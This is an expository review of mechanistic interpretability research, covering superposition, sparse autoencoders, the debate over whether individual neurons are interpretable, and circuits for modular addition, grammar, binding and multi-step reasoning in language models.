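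Researchers can switch between these claims without noticing. Yao and colleagues give the example of refusal, for which Arditi and colleagues reported a single direction. Arditi and colleagues added a vector in one experiment, where its length mattered, and removed everything along its direction in another, where its length did not. Both experiments worked, but they test different claims. The dispute over hierarchies also becomes clearer when stated as a question about which measure of angles researchers may use and why. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, but say that researchers must show that the same angles return in other training runs before treating them as more than facts about one run.

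Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, the layer, the feature and the test texts for every claim, and to say whether the model uses the direction or merely contains it. Different studies can also use the same name for different features. In one study, "gender" meant the change from "king" to "queen", and in another it meant biased assumptions about nurses.

Some of the shapes proposed for concepts are compatible. In the last layer, steering from "king" to "queen" moves an activation along a direction and across the boundary between two cells, and both descriptions follow from the same scores. The difference would matter only if cells led to a better way of steering, which Ma and Wolfinger leave to later work. They did test how well different definitions of a concept separate animals from plants. In Phi-2, the error was 11.1% for their cells, 12.1% for the vectors of Park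 and colleagues and 14.5% for Xiong's definition, but results varied by about five percentage points from run to run. In Gemma-2-2B, Park's vectors did best, with an error of 8.7% against 10.8% for the cells.

Lines and curves lead to different predictions about what a model will write when an activation is halfway between two values, and for days and months the evidence favours curves. Xiong's proposal also goes beyond directions, because it predicts that a concept's attributes are enough to place it among broader and narrower concepts. The sharpest conflict is over whether changing one concept must also change others. If independent concepts are at right angles under the causal inner product, it should be possible to make a piano more beautiful to the model without making it softer. To test this, researchers would have to build the beauty direction with and without that inner product in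 the same layer and compare the results. Park and colleagues used the causal inner product but did not study the middle layers, and Kozlowski and Boutyline did not use it.

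## What the basic units of meaning are

Even if every concept is a direction, a curve or a region, researchers still have to find out which of the possible ones a model uses. Neurons are a natural place to start because they are separate parts of the network, and each adds one fixed list of numbers to the residual stream. A neuron can have a function people understand, as neuron 892 in GPT-2 Large does by promoting "an". But most neurons seemed to have several unrelated functions, so many researchers began to look for the basic units elsewhere, and some of them returned to neurons in the autumn of 2026.

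### Neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things

The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 network that recognises what is in a photograph. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI reported that this neuron, in a late layer, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an introduction for general readers, adds cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Its firing doesn't reveal whether the picture shows a cat or a car, and it is hard to imagine a useful rule that applies to both cats and cars.

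Neurons in language models also seemed hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater had no idea what it did.

The leading explanation was superposition, which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied in very small networks in 2022. A model that needs to represent far more features than it has neurons can do so by giving them overlapping directions, if few of them occur at the same time.

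Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next part of the network reads a feature by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products. If only A is present, the activation is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 each for B and C. B and C are absent, so their readings should be 0, and the −0.5 is interference. A threshold that turns negative readings into zero removes this interference, leaving readings of 1, 0 and 0.

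If A and B are both present, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87). The readings are then 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after the threshold the network has the right two features at half their strength. If all three are present, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works only for rare features. If each occurs in 1% of texts, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about 3 texts out of 10,000. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks learned overlapping directions when features were rare, but represented only the most important features when they were common.

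Neither neuron in this example stands for a single feature, so studying them one at a time would reveal only mixtures. The first goes up for A and down for B and C, while the second separates B from C and does not respond to A. In a real layer, with thousands of neurons, most pairs of directions barely overlap, so the interference between two features can be far smaller than 0.5.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible cause of mixed neurons. Two features might lie at right angles to each other but diagonal to the neuron axes, at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron would then respond to both, even though the layer has a dimension for each.

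### A dictionary for activations

If a model packs its features together, researchers have to unpack them before they can study them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that attempts this. It has a large dictionary of items, each with its own direction **d** of length 1. For an activation **x**, it calculates how strongly each item is present, as a strength *f* that can't be negative, and rebuilds the activation as a sum:

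**x̂** = *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**d**ₙ

(Real versions also add a constant.) Training looks for the directions and strengths that make this loss as small as possible:

loss = |**x** − **x̂**|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The squared term is the copy's error. The other term penalizes the total strength, which pushes the autoencoder to use few items for each activation, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

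The activation (−0.5, 0.87) shows why the penalty can recover overlapping features. A dictionary with items only along the neurons' axes, such as (−1, 0) and (0, 1), needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. A dictionary that contains B needs only that item, at strength 1. Both dictionaries reproduce the activation perfectly, but the one with B has a smaller penalty, so training favours it.

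Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries on the 512 neurons of their one-layer model. One dictionary of 4,096 items included items for Arabic script, DNA sequences and legal language. The median item scored about 12 on the scale where the median neuron had scored 0. *What are polysemantic neurons* quotes Olah, by then at Anthropic, as saying that superposition was now "primarily an engineering problem", but also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt and others were less convinced.

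In 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their largest dictionary had 34 million items, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, fewer than 300 items were active per token. This looked much like a vocabulary, which has many entries but only a few in use at any moment.

### Where the dictionaries fell short

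The vocabulary has no natural size. Bricken and colleagues' 512-item dictionary had one item for base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. Their 4,096-item dictionary had three: one mainly for the digits, one mainly for the letters, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* presents the number of items as a "knob" for choosing how finely to view the model. This is useful for exploring, but it means the researcher decides how many units there are.

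Items can also develop gaps. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues found an item that appeared to mean "starts with S" but did not fire on the word "short", because a more specific item for "short" fired instead. They called this absorption. The loss function encourages it by penalizing the total strength of the active items. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of an S direction and a direction for the word itself, at right angles and each of length 1. Two separate items rebuild this activation with a total strength of 2. A single item that points halfway between the two directions rebuilds it with a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is smaller. The autoencoder therefore creates an exception to the rule about words that start with S.

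A larger worry is how much of the model the dictionary leaves out. Researchers can test this by replacing an activation with the autoencoder's copy and letting the model continue. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this in just one layer usually made a model predict about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Papers tended to report the increase in loss on a linear scale, which obscured the damage because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with the general point but replied that converting the loss into computation is hard to do reliably. OpenAI's own estimate for a 16-million-item dictionary for GPT-4 was about a tenth of the computation. Claude could also name all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found dictionary items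 for only about 60% of them.

Dictionaries also differ from run to run. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 items on the same part of a Llama model and the same data, changing only the random starting point. About 30% of the items were shared between runs. If the items were the model's own units, we would expect most of them to appear in every run. A readable label does not prove that an item is one of the model's own units either, because autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, can do well on some common measures of quality.

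Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that a dictionary doesn't explain how its items are arranged. For instance, it might list Monday and Tuesday as separate entries without recording that they are neighbours on a circle.

In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind published negative results on using sparse autoencoders to detect from a model's activations whether a user had harmful intentions. A simple linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Classifiers built from a few dictionary items did worse, particularly on the unfamiliar requests. The result shows that the dictionary had failed to isolate something that was present in the activations and easy to find with labels. The items could still be meaningful, since a probe can exploit any direction that separates the examples. After the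 test, the team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Sparse autoencoders remain in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes them as valuable for studying safety-related behaviour, but reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands of active items, many of them about syntax. One remedy is to average the activations over a whole reply before training the autoencoder. When a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the averaged autoencoder picked out wrong answers to number puzzles, while the ordinary one mostly picked out arithmetic and digits. But the averaged one was less precise in other ways. A judge model could use its items to pick the right reply out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary one.

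### The cat and the car reconsidered

Cammarata helped make the case against neurons as the basic units of meaning, but withdrew it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper argues that researchers had mistaken the faults of old tools and old networks for a property of neural networks in general.

The old method for finding out what a neuron detects was to have a program generate an image that activated the neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1 was trained on so many pictures of cats and dogs that these images often filled with whiskers and fur. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press account of the essay, explains that Cammarata constrained the program to make images that activate the network more as real photographs do, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron. The cat-and-car neuron turned out to detect a V shape,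 which is found in pointed fox faces, flames and the fronts of cars. Balls, wheels and round faces suppress it.

The evidence also went against the original example of superposition. In InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to be spread across a group of dog neurons and stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons. The supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, which helps the network recognise both dogs and cars.

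Cammarata also changed InceptionV1's design along the lines of newer networks, keeping its size and training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Among versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, the small ones had neurons for broad categories, such as cars, and the large ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. In a harsher test that 高 describes, Cammarata cut a layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Superposition predicts that each of the ten would respond to unrelated things. Instead, they responded to broader categories, and a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles. This is good evidence against superposition in that layer, but curves are easy to merge into a broader category. A layer that had to handle things with little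 in common would be a stronger test.

Cammarata explains neurons that still look mixed as the result of recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes, during training, to detect things related to those it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, although the first and last have nothing obvious in common.

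The problem with this explanation is that almost any two things can be connected in enough steps. Someone who already knows that a neuron responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" can find a link, but could perhaps find one for a random pair too. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers predicted which related things a neuron would start responding to, or showed that people find shorter and more natural chains between the things a real neuron responds to than between things chosen at random.

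Cammarata gives figures from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, and counts poles instead of neurons. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. In the older kind of neuron, the activation is almost never negative. A neuron in most recent models multiplies two weighted sums, after passing one of them, the gate, through a function that reduces negative values to nearly zero. If the gate's sum is 3, the function returns about 2.9, and if the other sum is −2, the neuron's activation is about −5.7. The neuron then adds its fixed list with all the signs reversed, so its positive and negative activations can have different roles.

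By this count, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Better tools explain some of this rise, but the two projects also studied different models and used different standards. Counting poles also raises the figure, because a neuron with a different job on each side counts as two poles with one job each rather than one neuron with two.

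### What a neuron does when it fires

Two studies in November 2026 tried to measure neurons by their effects. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. This is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that selects a few experts for each token.

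Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter for each token. They kept only the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The comparison with sparse autoencoders favours neurons, because they did this throughout the model, whereas a sparse autoencoder can considerably harm performance in a single layer. But as Bushnaq warned, a small percentage rise in a good model's loss can cancel the gains from a lot of training.

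They then traced which earlier neurons made a given neuron fire and which later ones used its output, and grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some were genuinely polysemantic.

The hardest part of the study tested whether plain-English descriptions of neurons predict anything. AI agents wrote the descriptions after experimenting on the neurons. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text 95% of the time. It could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In another test, the researchers disabled a neuron, which harmed the model's predictions, and then restored its activations at the strengths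 the judge had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because it is not difficult to tell, for example, a passage about Colorado from random text. The repair test is better evidence, because the judge has to guess the strength token by token and the model has to be able to use the result.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron contributes as well as what makes it fire. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens to translate the list of numbers a neuron adds to the residual stream into words. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John".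 Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, had published automatically generated descriptions of every neuron in this model, but their description of when this neuron activates does not mention John.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out, so they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one wrong, but those neurons mostly stood for things related to the fact.

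The 1% figure describes what a neuron adds on a single occasion, so it does not mean that the other 99% of neurons have one meaning. The John neuron passes although its inputs are unrelated. A neuron's effect on a single occasion is the right thing to measure for explaining a prediction, but it is less helpful for a grammar of meaning. A password cracker and an evangelist share little besides the name John, so this neuron is a unit of spelling or vocabulary. Wolfram's rule that objects can move would need a unit that groups elephants and stones because both are objects.

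### How thresholds and texts move the numbers

Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too literally, because it depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Similar idioms in two languages, for example, can count as one job or two. Another neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, so it has one job if researchers ignore the weak activations and several related jobs if they count them. Mistakes in the analysis can also make a neuron look messier than it is. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that it often fired when "boat" was about to come next, which a tool that looked only at earlier words could not detect. In smaller samples examined more closely, and counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

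This flexibility may explain why *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) still described polysemantic neurons as widespread. The paper defines a polysemantic neuron as one that responds to several distinct concepts, so the John neuron is polysemantic regardless of what it adds to the stream.

The result on sparsity is easier to check because it involves no judgement about meaning. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary models, though in one of them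 only by a factor of 1.4.

The share of neurons needed in the model that Tigges and colleagues tested depends on how one counts. They kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts but left another expert, which is always active, untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, it needs 12%. So the claim that only a minority of neurons matters on any token holds up, but a list of 286,000 neurons is still a very long description of one step of a calculation. A general account would need rules about groups of neurons.

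The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation should predict what a model does in new situations, not just on familiar material. The post suggests testing neurons on gibberish, on attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and on patterns that exist only in the prompt, which the model has to learn as it reads. On such texts, a neuron might play the same role as before or do something it never does on ordinary text. These tests are reasonable, and a description of a neuron that passed them would be much more useful than one that works only on web pages.

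### Choosing between a dictionary and the neurons

Some critics object more to the conclusions people drew from Cammarata's essay than to its examples. According to Newsroom America (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. "Hunch" describes recursive generalisation better than it describes the experiments of Tigges and colleagues. Hilton's figure, whatever its basis, could be true even if every neuron had a good label, just as a complete list of an engine's parts would not explain how it runs.

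Image networks also provide evidence that neurons are the wrong choice. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, a 2012 network, with the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on those directions were more complete and easier to understand. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran tests with units from image models and found that people understood dictionary items better than they understood neurons. Cammarata could reply that these results come from networks or tools with the faults the essay describes. Repeating the experiments on the redesigned InceptionV1 would test that reply.

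In language models, direct comparisons are more favourable to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons gave explanations as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons also worked about as well as trained methods, and it required no training.

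Dictionaries and neurons may suit different parts of a model. The feed-forward layers have neurons, but the residual stream between them has no built-in units and carries what all the layers have added. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress features in the stream and not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression more and overlaps in both places would create too much interference. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into separate working parts. The method produced fewer parts than neurons in the feed-forward layers, whereas superposition there should produce more. If Linsefors is right, researchers still need dictionaries to separate the overlapping directions in the stream, despite good results for neurons.

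Researchers would have to compare neurons and dictionary items in the same model, on the same texts and with the same number of active units per token to decide which are the better units for a given layer. They could then remove everything except the active units and measure how much worse the model predicts. They could also use a score from Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) that measures how clearly either kind of unit's activations differ between concepts. The most important test would be how well short descriptions of the units predict their effects on unfamiliar text. If the results were equal, neurons would be the better choice because they are already part of the model and introduce no reconstruction error. A dictionary would be worth the extra training if its items kept their meaning on texts where the descriptions of neurons failed, and if most of them reappeared when researchers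 retrained it.

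## Whether the units combine by rules

"Alice loves Bob" and "Bob loves Alice" contain the same words but describe different situations. If a model represented a sentence only by adding up the directions for its words, it would represent both sentences identically, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. So a grammar needs rules as well as units, whether the units turn out to be neurons or dictionary items. A rule here is an operation that works the same way on many different contents, including combinations that never occurred in training. Such operations are easiest to recognise in a network whose task has a known rule.

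### Adding numbers on a circle

The best understood example is a small network that adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network, which has one layer and 512 neurons, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Memorised answers would not help with new pairs, so the network could pass the test only by learning something that all the sums have in common.

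The network places each number on a circle at each of five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency *k*, the number *n* sits at an angle of *n* × *k* × 360/113 degrees, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. At frequency 14, for example, 55 sits at 293 degrees and 71 at 287 degrees. These angles add up to 580 degrees, which is one full turn plus 220 degrees. The number 13 also sits at 220 degrees, and it is the right answer because 55 + 71 = 126 = 113 + 13.

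The network can't simply add the angles, because it holds only their cosines and sines. It relies on two identities from trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The attention and feed-forward parts compute the right-hand sides approximately. The last step scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The cosine is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

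A single frequency would leave some wrong answers nearly tied with the correct one, 13. At frequency 14, the wrong answers 5 and 21 lie about 3 degrees from 13 and score 0.998. At frequency 35, they lie almost opposite 13 and score −0.99. If all five frequencies counted equally, 13 would score 5 in total and each of these wrong answers about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the network's loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the unexplained part of the output was mostly noise. Few other accounts of a network have passed such a strict test.

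The addition network first memorised its training pairs and got new pairs right only much later. This kind of delayed switch is called grokking, and Beckmann and Queloz note that the network usually becomes simpler when it happens. The circular method began to form after about 1,400 passes through the training data, long before the test results improved. Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, a part of the training program that steadily shrinks all the weights. The circular method works with smaller weights than a memorised table, so once the method worked, weight decay removed the table. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network never made the switch.

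Networks also learned multiplication on such a clock, but they seemed to use every frequency at once, and their method looked harder to interpret than the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), it looked that way because the networks were analysed with frequencies that suit addition. The networks use logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. On a clock with 7 hours, for instance, 3² = 9 lands on 2 and 3⁴ = 81 lands on 4. To multiply 2 by 4, one can add the exponents to get 3⁶ = 729, which lands on 1, as does 2 × 4 = 8. Wolfram's rule arrays may also look tangled because they have been analysed in terms that don't suit them.

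Neural networks can learn different mechanisms for a task that follows one simple rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits for modular addition, but proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies them.

### Sentences from an invented grammar

Addition combines two inputs once, but a grammar applies its rules repeatedly to the results of earlier steps. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether transformers can learn such rules. They wrote their own context-free grammars, whose rules each replace one symbol with a few others. In one grammar, the symbol 16 can become "15 15" or "13 15 13". After six rounds of replacement, only the symbols 1, 2 and 3 remain, in strings several hundred symbols long. They estimate that a person who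 knew the rules might need half an hour and scratch paper to check whether one string follows them.

They trained networks with the design of GPT-2 small on such strings, without showing them the rules. Given the first 50 symbols of a new string, the networks could usually complete it correctly. The hardest grammar probably allows more than 10⁸⁰ strings, so the networks could not have memorised them all. Wolfram's network for matching brackets, which failed on longer sequences, had about 400,000 weights. These networks had 86 million weights and were trained on a much harder language.

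Linear probes could also recover the hidden symbols above each position. For the hardest grammar, in a version of the network that records how far apart symbols are, the probes were 93% to 100% accurate, depending on the level. On an untrained network, they were 45% to 71% accurate.

A textbook program would parse these strings by dynamic programming, which solves short stretches first and then joins them. Suppose positions 1 to 5 form a B, positions 6 to 9 form a C, and a rule turns A into "B C". Then positions 1 to 9 form an A. To find this at position 9, the program must look up the result stored at position 5. The transformers' attention works in much the same way. Information about a phrase is stored around its last symbol, and attention runs especially from the last symbol of one phrase to the last symbol of the adjacent phrase. This evidence is only a similarity between the attention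 pattern and the algorithm, so it is weaker than the removal experiments on the addition network, and Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that they can't determine what each neuron does.

One of Allen-Zhu and Li's variants comes closer to Wolfram's semantic grammar. Each of its three final symbols stood for a class of words, much as "noun" does, and the classes could overlap. The network was trained only on the words, 300 in all, but it learned the classes and gave words of the same class similar embeddings. A transformer can therefore learn classes of words and the rules for combining them from strings alone. However, they had built a short grammar into the strings, so the experiment doesn't show whether English has a grammar for meaning.

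The networks also performed poorly when their input contained errors. When Allen-Zhu and Li randomly replaced about 15% of the symbols in the opening, networks trained on correct strings produced a valid continuation about 30% of the time. Adding errors to the training data raised this to between 60% and 82%, depending on the kind of error.

### Trees in English sentences

In "The dog that chased the cats barked", the word "barked" comes right after "cats", but its subject is "dog". Linguists draw such dependencies as a tree. In this one, "dog" is one step from "barked", while "cats" is three steps away, through "chased" and "dog". In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning looked for trees like this in BERT, an early Google model that learned to fill in missing words. They trained a linear map *B* to make distances between activations match distances in the tree:

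|*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)|² ≈ number of steps between words *i* and *j*

Here *h*ᵢ is the activation for word *i*. The distances matched well enough to reconstruct most of the links in new sentences. This was striking because BERT had not been trained on syntax trees, but a probe can show only that the activations contain this information.

Syntax may also take up very little of a model. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a version of GPT-2 with about 100,000 weights learned a grammar of English taken from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their syntax trees. The smallest published GPT-2 is more than a thousand times larger, so if language models contain a compact set of syntactic rules, those rules could easily go unnoticed among everything else. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that BERT-type models learned the upper levels of their hardest invented grammars less well than GPT-type models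 did. They suggest this is because a model can guess a missing word from perhaps 20 of the tokens around it, without the whole tree.

### Keeping track of who eats what

A syntax tree can show that Alice is the subject of "eats", but a model given several facts must also keep track of which person eats which food. Researchers call this binding. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and then asked what one of the people eats. The model might find the answer by searching for the name, or by position, as a person does with "the former" and "the latter".

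Zhou measured how the activation at the end of the question changed when the question switched from the first person to the second, and averaged the change over many lists. The result is what Zhou calls an ordinal vector. The hypothesis behind it is that the activation *h* is a sum:

*h* = *c* + *a*ₚ + a small error

The term *c* depends on the list as a whole, and *a*ₚ is an "address" for the fact in position *p*. The addresses are the same for all lists, so moving from the first fact to the second adds *a*₂ − *a*₁, whatever the facts are about.

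This can be tested on new names and foods. In one list, the first two of four facts are "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth." If a researcher asks what Petra eats and adds the vector that points from the first fact to the second, the model should answer "amaranth" instead of "buckwheat". In tests like this, the vector produced the intended answer 84% of the time in a Qwen model, 54% in a Gemma model and 36% in a Llama model. Random vectors of the same length almost never did.

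Another test separated the order of names from the order of facts. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When the question was about Carol, the activation was closer to the address of the second fact than to that of the third in at least 96% of cases in each of the three models. The vectors also add up as the formula requires. The step from the first fact to the second plus the step from the second to the third gives almost the same vector as the step from the first straight to the third, even when Zhou calculates the steps from separate lists.

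These addresses come closer to a rule of combination than anything else yet found in general-purpose language models, but they are less regular than the circle in the addition network. The shared addresses accounted for 66% of the variation between questions in Qwen, 49% in Llama and 29% in Gemma. In longer lists, the addresses of later facts lie closer together, and the first fact is the easiest to reach. In short paragraphs with other sentences between the facts, the success rate fell to between 14% and 45%. Zhou cites work by Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which found that models rely less on position in the middle of a long list and use other mechanisms there, including one based on the words themselves.

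The rule also emerged during training. After 5 billion tokens of training, the activations of the open model OLMo-2-7B followed the name in the question. By 42 billion tokens they followed the order of the facts, though the model still answered only half of the questions correctly.

### Operations and the words they apply to

Models can also represent a relation separately from the words it relates. In 2024, Eric Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors, which they calculated from a model's activations on examples of a task, such as giving the antonym of a word. Adding one of these vectors to the model's activations made the model carry out the task on a new word.

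Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. When asked for the opposite of "small", the model used one group of features for the operation (giving an antonym) and another for the word's meaning. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features, the model gave a synonym of "small". When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot". Both changes also worked in French and Chinese, though the replacement features came from English prompts.

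The operation and the word behave like a function and its argument in mathematics, where a function for antonyms or one for synonyms can be applied to any suitable word. But to change the operation, Lindsey and colleagues had to make the synonym features six times as strong as in their original prompt. The operation and the word may therefore be less cleanly separated in ordinary use.

If a context acted on every word as a fixed vector, it would shift all of them in the same direction by the same amount. Hu, Niu and Varma tested this in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and then into prompts that focused on something in particular, such as the concept's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. For each word they calculated the displacement:

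displacement = activation in the focused prompt − activation in the neutral prompt

The displacements typically pointed 38 to 50 degrees away from their average, whereas unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would be about 90 degrees apart. So the focused prompt has one effect that all words share, which a single vector can capture, and another that differs from word to word.

The second effect shows some regularity. Abstract words tended to move in more unusual directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less. These correlations were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers could also predict the displacement of a word they had left out by averaging the displacements of other words, with more weight on those that moved similarly to it in a different model. The predictions were clearly better than chance, but they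 require the word's own displacement in that other model, so they don't provide a rule for words nobody has measured. The pattern Hu and his co-authors found looks more like the preference for "strong tea" over "heavy tea", which is regular but can't be stated briefly.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

So far each example has involved a single step. Researchers at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to follow several steps in a row. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one. The researchers first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the feed-forward layers will add to the residual stream instead of reproducing an activation, using only a few features at a time. These features can then replace the neurons.

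For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. They also hold attention fixed, so that each token draws on earlier tokens exactly as it did in the original run. Each feature's input then becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and corrections:

contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* = strength of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

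The graph shows features as points and contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least important parts of the graph. This usually leaves a tenth of the points, which still account for about 80% of the behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to an unfinished sentence in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to supply the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and the graph shows two steps. First, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Then the Texas features combine with features for naming a capital, which the word "capital" has activated, to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin, presumably because the two cities often appear in the same texts.

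The graph describes the stand-in features, so the researchers had to test it on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the Texas features were largely unaffected, but the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

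That last experiment is the most informative, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce "Sacramento". The model must first represent the state, then find the capital of whichever state is represented. Each capital is still a separate fact, since no rule could supply it.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Combination can also run backwards, from a word the model has not yet written to the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped it choose "like", which set up a comparison with a starving rabbit.

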